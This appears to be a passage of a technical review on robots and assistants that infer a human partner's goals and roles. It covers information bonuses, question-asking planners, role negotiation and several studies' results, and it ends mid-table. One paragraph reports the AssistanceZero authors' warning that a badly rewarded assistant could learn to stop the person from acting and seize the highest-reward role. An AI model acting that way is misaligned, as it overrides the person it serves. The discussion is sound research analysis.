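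An exact POMDP solution avoids these errors but is usually too hard to compute. An information bonus needs only one Bayes update per response. It gives the robot a reason to wait when added to a planner that otherwise treats its belief as fixed. It can also reward information that would only become useful beyond the planner's horizon. However, the bonus has to be weighted, and no single weight is right for every belief.

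Approximate POMDP solvers are another option. The robot in *How to be Helpful?* supports a person assembling furniture but can see almost nothing, including how far the work has progressed. It can ask the person whether a step is finished or, if that is likely enough, move on without asking. The planner compares these options without adding a bonus for gaining information.

### Planning with more goals than anyone could list

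The largest test of this kind of planning uses the block-building video game Minecraft. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in which a person constructs a house and the assistant must help without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The team gains 1 point for each block correctly placed or broken and loses 1 for each mistake.

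Laidlaw and colleagues began with a fixed model of how the person builds. This makes the assistant's task a POMDP, an equivalence they attribute to Shah and colleagues (2020). An assistant that solves it well should work on the parts of the house that are already clear while learning about the rest from the person's actions. It can dig a foundation knowing very little about the finished house, but it needs to know a lot before adding the final decorations.

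A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, because early in training most of its blocks were wrong. A block that is right with probability $q$ earns $2q-1$ points on average, so guessing loses points until the assistant is right more than half the time. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could give it a reason to stop the person from acting and do the work itself. In a task with roles, such an assistant would have a reason to claim the role with the highest reward before the person could.

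Their own algorithm separates prediction from action. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict the house and the person's next move, and a tree search uses these predictions to compare plans. With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house. The pair completed 80% of it, compared with 71% for the simulated person alone, and the person took 158 actions instead of 200.

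The objective has no bonus for gaining information, but the search should still be able to value an action for what the person's response would reveal, because the network's predictions depend on the history. The paper's examples, however, mostly show the assistant doing useful work and responding to evidence rather than probing. In one, it watches the person outline the foundation and then digs it out. In another, it builds the walls too high, sees the person break one block, and removes the other extra blocks itself.

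A robot can find out the wall's height by guessing, and a wrong guess does little harm. An extra block loses a point, but breaking it earns the point back, so only the work is wasted. If the robot takes the wrong role and the person can't take it back, the mistake can't be undone in this way.

In the human study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Planning under uncertainty can therefore help people even when the number of possible goals is enormous, but the study doesn't separate the benefit of seeking information from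 the benefit of using what the person reveals anyway.

Laidlaw and colleagues see the same short-horizon problem in chatbots. Rewarding a chatbot for single highly rated responses discourages it from asking clarifying questions, because the answers help only in later turns. They propose training on whole conversations in which the task is initially unknown, so that asking a useful question would increase the chatbot's total reward.

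### Waiting, useful work or a question

A robot that needs to know more before it commits can wait for the person to act, take a *general action* in the meantime, or ask. A general action is useful for many of the goals the person might have. In the monster game, the robot might gather ammunition, which the team will need no matter who shoots.

The table compares these options at even odds. The costs and error rates are invented. The error rate is the probability that the person's choice or answer indicates the wrong role.

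| What the robot does first | Cost | Error rate | Team's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes bait at once | 0 | No evidence | 5.0 |
| Waits a turn | 0.5 | 10% | 5.6 |
| Gathers ammunition | 0.1 | 10% | 6.0 |
| Asks which role the person wants | 0.8 | 2% | 5.6 |

Doing useful work is the way to delay choosing a role that loses the least here, because the robot gives up only the difference between gathering ammunition now and doing it later. But as with waiting, the robot learns something only if the person chooses a role in the meantime. If the person is politely waiting for the robot to go first, the robot loses something and gains nothing from either option, but asking a question can still work.

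Javdani and colleagues measured how much help a robot can give before it knows the goal. In one experiment, people used a joystick to steer a robot arm with a fork towards a bite of food. A conventional system, which waits until it can predict the goal confidently, took 29.4 seconds on average to begin helping and helped only 31% of the time. The alternative used QMDP to orient the fork and move it towards all the bites at once. Users said this early help was the most useful, since getting the fork into position took up most of the task.

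With the QMDP system, people reached their goals faster and used the joystick less in both the feeding task and a simpler grasping task. They preferred it for feeding but showed no clear preference for grasping. In a gift-wrapping task, where the robot had to stamp one box while the person wrapped another, people spent less time idle and colliding with the robot. Results for total time were mixed because the conventional system could use a better motion planner once it was confident of the goal.

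General actions aren't always available. If the robot's hand is far from two objects that lie in roughly the same direction, moving forward helps with both, but if the hand is directly between them, moving towards one means moving away from the other. The robot then has to wait for more evidence, ask, or act on a guess.

### Deciding when a question is worth asking

*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the value of information to a robot's questions. Its planner, COIL, handles a sequence of objects that have to go where the person wants them. For each object, the robot can do the job itself, leave it to the person, ask the person to teach it a skill, or ask for their preference. Before asking about a preference, COIL plans the remaining work once for each possible answer and averages the costs. COIL asks when that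 average plus the cost of the question is no higher than the cost of its current plan.

In the simulations, asking a preference question carried a penalty of 20, and putting an object in the wrong place carried a penalty of 100. With three equally likely places, a guess has an expected penalty of about 67, so the question is worth asking if the robot will place the object itself. If the person will place it, the robot gains nothing from the answer.

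Who should do the work depends largely on how often an object turns up. Each job cost 10 if the robot did it and 80 if the person did. Suppose teaching the robot a skill costs 100 and the skill works for only one kind of object. If the object appears once, teaching, asking and placing cost 130 in total, compared with 80 for the person, so the person should do it. If it appears twice, the robot's total is 140, compared with 160 for the person. If teaching costs 200, the object has to appear four times before teaching the robot lowers the total cost.

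Vats and colleagues compared COIL with a robot that asked whenever its confidence was low and with one that chose questions by information gain. Each number is an average over 30 simulated sequences of 15 objects.

| Cost of teaching a skill | COIL: preference questions, total cost | Confidence threshold: preference questions, total cost | Information gain: preference questions, total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
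| 50 | 4.4, 631 | 6.9, 631 | 6.9, 631 |
| 100 | 4.1, 840 | 6.9, 893 | 6.9, 974 |
| 200 | 0.5, 1,158 | 6.9, 1,200 | 6.9, 1,310 |

The totals in the top row are equal because teaching, asking and placing an object once cost $50+20+10=80$, the same as leaving it to the person. At a teaching cost of 100, the confidence-based robot asked about some objects that it then left to the person, while the information-gain robot had the person teach it every skill. At 200, both robots asked about objects that they then left to the person, and COIL's advantage over the confidence threshold was not statistically significant.

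The difference in questions was larger in a test with a physical robot sorting objects from a conveyor belt. Over four runs of 20 objects, COIL made 1.5 preference requests on average and the confidence-based robot made 14. But COIL has to know in advance which tasks are coming, and the researchers chose the costs of the person's time. If the tasks were less predictable, the robot would also have to estimate how often it could use an answer.

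*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule for a robot that helps someone cook. The person starts with a vague request, such as something sweet and healthy for breakfast, and then takes turns with the robot. A language model generates dishes that fit the request and the person's actions so far, and the robot chooses steps that suit the likely dishes. The system, BALI, can also ask questions, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled.

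Ghose and colleagues describe BALI as asking only when the expected information gain outweighs the cost of interrupting. The rule they give for when to ask actually uses the robot's current entropy:

$$H(b)>C(t)\,\log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of plausible dishes. The interruption cost $C(t)$ is highest just after a question, then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot uses expected information gain only to choose which question to ask, so it may interrupt even if none of its questions would help much.

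Since $\log n$ is the highest entropy possible with $n$ dishes, the rule compares the cost of interrupting with how evenly the probability is spread among them. The robot is therefore as ready to ask when two dishes are equally likely as when sixteen are. The rule also doesn't account for whether the answer would change the robot's next step. If the person is making either pasta or rice, and both start with boiling water, the robot could put the water on and perhaps learn the answer without asking.

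For simplicity, BALI also treats every answer as equally likely when it averages the remaining entropy, which can lead it to choose a less informative question. Suppose there are eight equally likely dishes, or 3 bits of uncertainty. A question that divides them into two groups of four provides 1 bit. Asking "Is it the parfait?" provides only 0.54 bits on average, because the answer is usually no. If the robot gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, it calculates 1.6 bits for the parfait question and chooses it instead.

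Ghose and colleagues tested BALI with simulated people in 967 cooking tasks, each using one of 30 recipes. The simulated people made no mistakes, so the robot caused any extra steps. When the robot didn't know the possible recipes, it made 4.90 mistakes per task if it couldn't ask questions. If it could, it made 4.10 with a small language model and 3.12 with a larger one. It asked 1.94 questions on average. If the 4.90 also comes from the small model, each question prevented about 0.4 mistakes, so asking is worthwhile only if an interruption is less than half as bad as a mistake.

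The accuracy figures for the same tests are harder to interpret. When the robot could ask questions, its last wrong guess about the dish came 6–7% of the way through the task, but it identified the dish correctly in only 75–79% of time steps. With no wrong guesses after the first 7%, it should have been right in at least 93% of time steps, so the number of mistakes is safer evidence.

When the robot knew all 30 recipes and many ways to prepare each one, asking questions raised its accuracy from 68% to 95% but prevented few mistakes. It made 0.12 mistakes per task without questions and none with them. It asked 1.23 questions per task, or about ten for every mistake avoided. Even without questions, the robot usually chose steps that suited the right dish, though it didn't know which dish that was.

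With known recipes but without this bank of methods, BALI made 1.92 mistakes without questions and 1.64 with them, compared with 2.12 for a planner that steered towards informative choices instead of asking. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with a physical robot and members of their research group. The system worked outside a simulation, although it took 12–14 seconds to compute each step. The trials do not show how people feel about the questions.

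The effort of answering a question also reduces its net value. The planner in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) chooses what to suggest to a person by considering both what the reply would reveal and how hard the proposal is to evaluate. A question about a single ingredient can therefore have a higher net value than one that asks the person to compare two complete menus, even if both have the same expected information gain.

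### Negotiating who does what

The questions in the cooking task are about the goal, but a robot can also ask about roles. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, tested a mobile robot that negotiates who will do each step of a household task. Their system, MICoBot, compares the robot's expected time for a step, including the time it would lose by failing, with an adjusted cost for the person:

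$$\text{cost of asking the person}=\frac{\alpha\,T_H}{p_H}$$

$T_H$ is the time the person would need, $\alpha$ is the value of their time relative to the robot's, and $p_H$ is the estimated probability that they will agree to help. Suppose a step takes the person 10 seconds and the robot 45, and $\alpha=3$. If the person is 90% likely to agree, asking counts as 33 seconds of the robot's time, which is less than 45, so the robot asks. If they are only 50% likely to agree, asking counts as 60 seconds, so the robot does the step itself.

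Eighteen people each did one task twice, once with MICoBot and once with a robot whose decisions came directly from a language model. The task was to pour the contents of a package into a bowl, assemble a toy car, or pack a gift box. They sat on a couch and could help as much or as little as they liked.

| | MICoBot | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 78% | 28% |
| Steps completed | 94% | 58% |
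| Share of steps done by the person | 40% | 18% |
| Requests for help per trial | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Participants who preferred it | 78% | 22% |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

People preferred the robot that asked more of them, probably in part because it usually got the job done. The language model often assigned the robot steps it couldn't perform, and never completed the toy car or the gift box. MICoBot had learned from simulations which steps the robot was likely to fail at. The study therefore shows the value of asking for help when the robot needs it, but gives less evidence about the value of asking people what they would like to do.

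The conversations revealed a willingness to help that a single request would have missed. With MICoBot, the acceptance rate for requests rose from 55% to 86% after discussion. One participant first told the robot to open the package itself, then agreed to do it after the robot explained that it couldn't use the scissors.

MICoBot's formula includes the cost of asking but not the value of what the robot would learn about the person from the reply. In the example above, a robot that starts with $p_H=0.5$ does the step itself even if the person would gladly have helped, so it never gets a reply that could correct its estimate. The person can prevent this by speaking up, because MICoBot treats their requests as constraints on how it divides the work. In simulation, the system did slightly worse when only the robot could start a conversation. It did much worse when only the person could, because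 the robot then couldn't ask for help with steps it was unable to do.

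## A robot that waits before taking a role

A robot can ask its partner who should do what, or it can wait a turn and see which role the partner takes. Zhao and colleagues, whose spaceship example showed how an early commitment can hide a preference, developed the idea of waiting into a game, two algorithms and a set of experiments.

### A game with three rewards

They call the game Interactive Contribution Preference Learning. It resembles an assistance game, since both partners try to maximize one shared total and the robot doesn't know part of it. Here the total has three parts:

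$$R(s,a_R,a_H;\theta)=R_{\text{task}}(s,a_R,a_H)+R_{\text{robot}}(s,a_R)+R_{\text{human}}(s,a_H;\theta)$$

The task reward depends on what the partners get done together. The robot reward depends on which jobs the robot does, and it can reflect how hard those jobs are for the robot. For instance, a two-finger gripper may drop a smooth bowl, so the robot earns less for handling bowls. Both partners know the task and robot rewards. The human reward depends on which jobs the person does, and only the person knows it. On each turn, the partners choose their actions at the same time, and then each sees what the other did. They see the team's total reward only when the round ends.

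Zhao and colleagues keep the parts of the reward separate, rather than having the robot learn a single combined reward, so that knowledge about a person carries over to other robots. Someone who likes handling glasses will still like handling them if the next robot has a better gripper, even if the best division of the work is different.

The human reward doesn't include the person's preferences about which tasks the robot does. In the paper's opening example, someone unloading a dishwasher wants to handle the glasses because they don't trust the robot with anything fragile. The game can represent this only as a preference for handling glasses. If the person then leaves the room, the robot has no reason to avoid the glasses, even though the person would want it to. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and to remove it they would have to make the human reward depend on the robot's actions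 too.

### Learning from the person's choice

To interpret a choice, the robot assumes that the person expects it to respond in the best possible way. For each possible human reward, it works out the highest total the team could get after the person's action:

$$r_{\text{best}}(a_H;\theta)=\max_{a_R}R(a_R,a_H;\theta)$$

In the monster game, a person who prefers bait expects the team to earn 6 if they take bait and 3 if they shoot, so they should take bait.

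Because this person chooses what is best for the team, they don't always take the role they would enjoy most. Suppose the robot earned 5 as bait and 1 as shooter, and the person valued bait at 3 and shooting at 2. The team would earn 4 with the person as bait and 7 with the robot as bait, so the person would shoot despite preferring bait. The robot could conclude only that the person doesn't prefer bait by more than 4, which is enough to divide the work.

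The robot doesn't use these totals directly in its update. It gives a possible human reward a score of 0.9 if the person's action was the best one available under that reward, and 0.1 if it wasn't. The new belief is

$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,e^{\beta\times\text{score}}$$

Under this rule, the robot learns nothing from a forced action because every possible reward gets the same score, 0.9.

The scores also make the robot learn slowly. At $\beta=1$, an action that fits one reward and not another multiplies the odds in favor of the first by $e^{0.8}\approx2.2$. In the monster game, if the person chooses bait, the robot's estimate of the probability that they prefer it rises from 0.50 to 0.69. If they choose it in the next two rounds as well, the estimate rises to 0.83 and then 0.92. Even when the robot knows the person's reward, it predicts that they will pick the best of four available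 actions only about 43% of the time.

### Two planners

The simpler of the two robots is the Bayesian Learner, or BaL. After each turn, it updates its belief and takes the action with the highest expected total. It uses the human model to predict the person's action on the current turn. For later turns, it assumes that both partners will take the pair of actions that looks best under its present belief, so it is one of the planners that ignore future learning.

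The Bayesian Information Seeking Learner, or BaISL, adds a bonus for information. It picks the action with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(a_R)\big]+\alpha\,I(a_R)$$

where $Q$ is the total that BaL would calculate and $\alpha$ switches the bonus on or off. The bonus itself is

$$I(a_R)=H(b)-\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a_H'}H(b\mid s',a_H')\Big]$$

Here $s'$ is the state on the next turn and $a_H'$ is an action the person could take there. The bonus is highest for actions that lead to a state where the person can take a very revealing action.

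BaISL looks a turn ahead because the partners move simultaneously. The robot's action can't affect what the person does on the same turn, but it can change what they are able to do on the next one. Zhao and colleagues score the next state by its best-case entropy because they want the robot to give the person an opportunity to be informative, whether or not the person takes it. Simultaneous moves don't require this best-case scoring. The robot already has a model that predicts the person's actions, and could have used it to average over their next choice.

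Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to be either type in the monster game, and $\beta=1$. If both roles will still be open on the next turn, the person's choice can lower the entropy from 1 bit to 0.89, so the bonus is 0.11. If the robot has taken the bait role by then, the bonus is 0.

At even odds, the average gain from the person's choice is also 0.11 bits. If the robot is already 80% sure that the person prefers bait, the average gain falls to 0.07 bits, but the best-case bonus rises to 0.25. In the best case, the person now confirms what the robot already thinks, so the bonus can be highest when the robot is unlikely to learn much from the person's choice.

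The bonus also leaves out one advantage of waiting, as does BaL's planning step. The person may reveal something on the current turn, regardless of what the robot does at the same moment. But only a robot that has waited can still use this evidence to choose its role.

### An error in the printed switch

The text of the paper says that the switch $\alpha$ turns the bonus off when the leading hypotheses, the human rewards with the highest probability, all predict the same action. At that point, learning which of them is correct wouldn't help the robot predict what the person will do. The printed formula is, in simplified notation,

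$$\alpha=\Big|\bigcap_{\theta\,\in\,\text{leading}}\{\text{most likely actions under }\theta\}\Big|$$

This counts the actions that all the leading hypotheses predict, which appears to be the reverse of what the text describes. In the monster game at even odds, the two leading hypotheses predict different actions, so $\alpha=0$ and there is no bonus. Once the person's choice makes one type more likely than the other, that type is the only leading hypothesis, and $\alpha=1$. The bonus would therefore be missing when the robot is most uncertain and would appear after it had learned something.

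The paper's notation is stricter still, because it takes the intersection over every hypothesis. Any hypothesis that isn't leading contributes an empty set, so $\alpha$ would nearly always be 0 and BaISL would behave like BaL.

The experiments probably used a correct version of the formula, because in the spaceship example BaISL waits on its first turn while BaL takes bait, and with $\alpha=0$ both would have done the same thing. A formula that matches the text would set $\alpha$ to 1 when the leading hypotheses share no predicted action, and to 0 otherwise.

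Even with this correction, the switch is abrupt. In the monster game, the bonus turns off after one choice by the person, when the robot is only 69% sure of their type. With more possible rewards, several usually stay tied as the most likely, and the bonus returns if they predict different next actions by the person. The bonus also has no adjustable weight. If the robot measures entropy in bits, one bit always counts as much as one unit of reward. At even odds in the monster game, waiting would therefore be worth an extra 0.11 with $\beta=1$ but almost 1 with $\beta=10$, regardless of how useful the information is to the robot.

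### Clearing a table

In the main simulation, a person and a robot had to clear three objects from a table. One was heavy and fragile, one was heavy and sturdy, and one was light and fragile. To move a heavy object, both partners had to choose it on the same turn. The team earned 2 points for each object and lost 1 for each turn.

Zhao and colleagues drew the person's values at random between 1 and 10, and gave the robot the same values in shuffled order. The robot knew the person's values but not which action each one belonged to. With four values, that leaves 24 possible human rewards. A real robot would know much less, because nobody would have told it how strong the person's preferences were.

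The simulation covered 100 random configurations with six rounds each. The main score was the share of the best possible total that the team earned in the sixth round. Zhao and colleagues compared BaL and BaISL with two other robots. One used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established method that here learned a single reward for the whole team. The other, which they call "pedagogic", was the robot from the spaceship example that expects people to teach it.

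There were three kinds of simulated people. The first expected the robot to respond perfectly, as BaL and BaISL assume. The second treated all of the robot's possible actions as equally likely, which none of the robots assumed. The third chose actions that would teach the robot. Each kind had a version that made no mistakes and a noisier version with $\beta=1$.

BaL and BaISL did best with the first two kinds of people, and reached the best possible total in later rounds when those people made no mistakes. The pedagogic robot did best with people who taught. Zhao and colleagues say in their abstract that their method improves performance with "some, but not all" simulated partners.

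The information bonus made little difference. BaISL scored lower than BaL in the first round, partly because it sometimes did nothing, and with noisier people, seeking information also lowered its score in the second. In later rounds it did about as well as BaL or slightly better, but the improvement was not significant. The final-round score leaves out BaISL's lower scores at the start, so it favours a robot that waits.

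In further tests with 50 configurations, BaISL's performance barely changed when the score for a fitting action varied from 0.6 to 1.0, or when the person was more or less reliable than the robot assumed. The person still chose according to the robot's general model, so the tests don't show what would happen if that model were wrong.

### Competing for the same role

The bonus was more useful in Team Space Fortress, the spaceship game, where once one partner moves into position, the other can no longer take that role. Zhao and colleagues ran 20 random configurations of three rounds each and report that BaISL consistently beat BaL and the maximum-entropy robot. With noisier people, they mention a lead over BaL only for the first two kinds.

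BaISL was not clearly better than the pedagogic robot. The two performed about equally with the first two kinds of people when those people made no mistakes, and the pedagogic robot did better with people who taught. The pedagogic robot was also generally ahead in the first two rounds with people who made more mistakes. These results support adding the bonus to BaL, but they don't show that waiting is the best approach to the game.

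Zhao and colleagues observed that BaISL helped in the decluttering task when both partners preferred the same object and the person valued it more than the robot did. The monster game shows why. In the table, the robot earns 2 as bait and 1 as shooter, so it would choose bait if it didn't wait. If it waits, the team's total falls by $c$, but the person chooses whichever role is better for the team.

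| Person's values | Total if the robot takes bait at once | Total if the robot waits | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait 1, shooting 5 | 7 | $7-c$ | $-c$ |
| Bait 3, shooting 2.5 | 4.5 | $4.5-c$ | $-c$ |
| Bait 5, shooting 1 | 3 | $6-c$ | $3-c$ |

In the first row, the partners want different roles, so their choices don't conflict. In the second, both want to be bait, but the robot would lose more by giving it up, so it should take that role anyway. The last row is the only one where the robot's early move can cause a loss that waiting would prevent.

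The decluttering task probably contained few cases like the last row. The partners had to handle the heavy objects together, so the light object was the only role one could take from the other. With four values in random order, both partners would value the light object most in about 1 configuration in 16. Even then they would value it equally, because the robot had the same four values as the person, in a different order. The person could have more to lose only if their next-best option was worse than the robot's. Waiting can also help in some other configurations, but averaging over all 100 configurations would hide a benefit that appeared in only a few.

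### Five people try the robots

Five people took part in a pilot study with a similar decluttering task. Each controlled one of two robot arms on a screen and worked with all four robots, for three rounds each. After two practice tasks, the teams achieved these average scores in their final round:

| Robot | Share of the best possible total |
|---|---|
| BaISL | 86% |
| BaL | 72% |
| Maximum entropy | 62% |
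| Pedagogic | 48% |

Participants also rated BaISL highest as a partner and were most convinced that it had learned what they wanted. Zhao and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was so small. The 14-point gap between BaISL and BaL could come from just one participant, if that person scored 70 points higher with BaISL and the other four scored the same with both.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the pedagogic robot did badly because its human model was less realistic than theirs. It may also have done badly because its method was designed for people who see the robot's move before choosing their own, and in this task both moved at once.

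The researchers name several limits besides the size of the pilot. The simulated people followed fixed rules, and both tasks were simple. Robots may have constraints that don't fit easily into a reward for each action, such as deadlines or likely errors. BaISL also looks only one turn ahead for information, so it can't plan a series of moves that would eventually give the person an informative choice. Zhao and colleagues think this simplicity may make it easier for people to understand how the robot learns.

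### Later work on contribution preferences

Zhao was also joint first author on the COIL paper. COIL is a planner for a robot that asks about a person's preferences when the answer should lower the cost of the remaining work. Vats and colleagues describe questions about how to grip an object or where to put it. COIL uses fixed costs to decide who does each job, and in the simulations the person's cost is the same for every object. The robot therefore learns how the person wants the work done, but not which jobs they would like to do.

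*Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, a doctoral dissertation (Zhao, 2026), covers adapting to a partner's preferences early on, then turns to robots that estimate their own uncertainty, ask for help and negotiate when to hand over control. Zhao finds that a robot's uncertainty only partly matches people's judgments of when they need to step in, and so adjusts the robot's requests for help to what people prefer. This finding is relevant to BaISL because its bonus depends entirely on the robot's uncertainty. A person might want a say in a decision that the robot is certain about, or might not care about one that it is unsure of.

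A robot can sometimes keep working while leaving a choice open. In the Tangram experiment by Merlo and colleagues, the robot avoided pieces that could conflict with what the person was doing. Among the remaining pieces, it followed any spoken request and otherwise took the one farthest from the person's hand. People spent significantly less time idle than they did with assigned roles. The distance rule is only a rough substitute for knowing what the person wants, since a faraway piece might be one they hoped to place.

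*Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes a system that chooses whether the robot should lead or follow based partly on how the choice affects the worker's stress and performance. Stress could be another sign that someone dislikes a role, even when they had no choice about taking it, though it can have many other causes.

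Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, take a different approach and keep the roles fixed. Their robot passes ingredients to a person who assembles a pizza. The robot has no preferences of its own, and the person's preferences cover the whole collaboration:

$$R_{\text{pref}}=w^\top\phi_R(s,a_R)+w^\top\phi_H(s,a_H)$$

The features $\phi_R$ and $\phi_H$ describe how the robot's and the person's actions relate to preferences such as adding cheese before sauce. The weights $w$ are the same for both partners, so if the person adds the cheese first, the robot can infer that it should also bring the cheese first. The game that Zhao and colleagues defined doesn't allow this inference because its human reward covers only the person's own jobs.

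The robot learns from the person's actions and from two buttons the person can press to approve or reject what the robot does. In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the average error in the weights was 0.15 with both kinds of evidence, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. The robot learned less accurately when it misjudged how reliable the person's actions were.

In a study with 21 people who each made three pizzas, the corresponding errors were 0.85, 0.91 and 1.01, but the overall difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.07$). Candon and colleagues also estimated that a robot using the learned weights would act against the person's preferences 36% of the time with both kinds of evidence, 33% with actions alone and 47% with buttons alone, so adding buttons to actions brought no benefit on this measure. They did all the learning afterwards from recorded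 data, so participants never worked with a robot that had adapted to them.

Because the roles are fixed, this robot can't find out whether the person would rather pass ingredients than assemble the pizza. It can still learn their preferences within their role, but what it learns depends on which ingredients it puts within reach. If only the sauce is there, the person can add it or send it back. If the sauce and the cheese are both there, their first choice shows which order they prefer. Candon and colleagues chose not to study active learning, so their robot doesn't look for chances to learn this way. Putting out both ingredients would also go against some people's preferences, since one preference in the study was to have no more than one ingredient on the shared workspace at a time.

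## Steering toward choices that tell goals apart

A robot that waits for its partner to take a role gives up a turn. In a task with many steps, it can often do something useful and still leave the person a choice that reveals their goal. Debasmita Ghose, Oz Gitelson and colleagues built a planner for this in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* and tested it in a game of hide-and-seek and in a kitchen, where the robot has to work out which dish the person is making.

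### Critical decision points

A *critical decision point* is a state in which the person's next action depends on their goal. Suppose the person is making either a salad or a stew. If they fetch an onion, the robot doesn't learn which dish it is, because both recipes need one. Once all the vegetables are on the counter, the person is at a critical decision point, because they next have to put the vegetables in a bowl for the salad or a pan for the stew.

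The planner scores a state by how much the possible goals disagree about what the person would do next:

$$M(s)=\sum_{i<j}D\big(P(a_H\mid g_i,s),\;P(a_H\mid g_j,s)\big)$$

Here $P(a_H\mid g_i,s)$ is the modelled probability that a person with goal $g_i$ takes action $a_H$ in state $s$, which can include the history so far. $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. One option is total variation, which is 0 if two goals lead to the same behaviour and 1 if they never lead to the same action. A state counts as a critical decision point if $M$ is above a chosen threshold.

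People can pursue the same goal in several ways, and the human model averages over them. For example, someone making a parfait might fetch either the yogurt or the glass first. If people making a smoothie are split in the same way, the two goals' averages are identical and add nothing to $M$.

A weakness of $M$ is that it does not depend on the robot's belief. Suppose the robot assigns probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 to three possible goals. In state A, only the third goal leads to a different action, while in state B only the second does.

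| | Disagreeing pairs ($M$) | Expected information gain | $M$ weighted by belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A: third goal stands out | 2 | 0.14 bits | 0.02 |
| State B: second goal stands out | 2 | 1.00 bits | 0.25 |

$M$ gives both states the same score, although the person's action in state A will almost certainly tell the robot only that they don't want the unlikely third goal. The last column corrects this by multiplying each pair's disagreement by the probabilities of the two goals:

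$$M_b(s)=\sum_{i<j}b(g_i)\,b(g_j)\,D_{ij}$$

Golovin, Krause and Ray used the same weights for a related problem in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010). Their method links two hypotheses only if they belong to different classes, and chooses tests that cut these links. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) gives each link a weight equal to the product of the probabilities of the two hypotheses. A robot could ignore differences that don't matter by putting recipes that need the same help in the same class.

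Ghose and colleagues present the independence from belief as an advantage. They argue that a robot maximizing information gain may keep exploring states it is uncertain about, even if those states are unlikely to reveal the goal. This can't happen if the belief is accurate, because such states have low expected information gain by definition. Their argument is stronger when the belief is wrong. If the person does want the third goal, their action in state A identifies it at once, but in state B they act like someone with the first goal, and the robot becomes 96% sure of the wrong answer.

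### A tree of futures and a problem of signs

To reach a critical decision point, the robot builds a tree of possible futures in which its own moves alternate with the person's. In the kitchen, the tree is four moves deep and follows the five most likely actions at each move, so it has up to 625 endpoints. The robot scores each endpoint, takes the first step towards the one with the best score and then replans.

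If the best-scoring endpoint depends on the person making a convenient move, the robot plans as if they will make it, instead of averaging over what they might do along the way. The best-case bonus in BaISL, the robot that waits before taking a role, is optimistic in the same way.

In its general form, the cost has one part for the task and one for information:

$$J=\lambda_1C_{\text{task}}+\lambda_2M$$

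The robot is supposed to seek high values of $M$, but because it minimizes $J$, the printed formula with positive weights steers it toward low values. If two endpoints have the same task cost and disagreement scores of 1 and 4, the robot picks the one with a score of 1 and so avoids the critical decision point. The formula needs a minus sign in front of $\lambda_2M$ to match the text.

The kitchen robot doesn't use $M$ directly. Its cost is

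$$C=\lambda_1\,G(F)+\lambda_2\,\text{dissimilarity}\big(b(h),\,b(F)\big)$$

with $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=10$, which the researchers chose by experiment. $F$ is a possible sequence of future actions, and $G(F)$ is its generality, meaning how often people pursuing the various recipes would produce that sequence. The second term compares the robot's belief based on what the person has done so far, $b(h)$, with the belief it would form from the future sequence, $b(F)$.

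It is unclear whether either term has the right sign. The robot is supposed to prefer general actions, so $G$ should lower the cost. The "dissimilarity" is calculated as cosine similarity, which is 1 when two beliefs match and falls as they diverge. Suppose the robot assigns 90% probability to a parfait and 10% to oatmeal. A future that suggests the same odds has a similarity of 1.00, one that suggests even odds has 0.78, and one that reverses the odds has 0.22. A robot that minimizes this number looks for futures that contradict its belief, and it prefers an uninformative future to one that confirms the belief.

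That would fit the stated aim of maximizing changes in belief. But Ghose and colleagues later write that the term keeps the robot from changing its belief sharply, which requires the opposite sign. They also report that, with this term alone, the robot chose actions that helped in the moment but was poor at predicting the goal, which fits the opposite sign better. The results therefore show how well their program worked, but not whether $M$ is a good measure of information.

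Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, a paper on people who switch goals midway, use a simpler cost with an explicit minus sign:

$$C=-\sum_{\text{robot's moves}}(\text{number of plausible goals the action supports})$$

A goal is plausible if everything the person has done so far would help to achieve it. If four recipes are plausible and all of them need a spoon, fetching the spoon has a cost of −4, while fetching an ingredient for only one of them has a cost of −1. The sum leaves out the person's actions, because including them would favour futures in which the person takes the actions that serve many goals. The formula does not measure information, but the person's choices become more informative because the robot does the work most likely to be useful.

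### Using up the general actions

The mechanism depends on the kitchen's rule that neither partner can repeat an action or skip a turn. Each time the robot takes an action that many recipes need, the person has one fewer such action left, and soon they have to do something specific to their dish.

In the main example, the two most likely dishes after the person's first move are a parfait and oatmeal. The robot fetches a spoon, which both need. The person then has to choose between the sugar for a parfait and the salt for oatmeal, and takes the sugar. The robot concludes that they are making a parfait and fetches a glass.

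A simplified version shows how much the robot's choice matters. Suppose the parfait and the oatmeal are equally likely. Both still need a spoon and oats, the parfait also needs sugar, and the oatmeal also needs salt. The person picks at random among the items their dish still needs.

| What the robot has fetched | Parfait maker can fetch | Oatmeal maker can fetch | Information from the next choice |
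|---|---|---|---|
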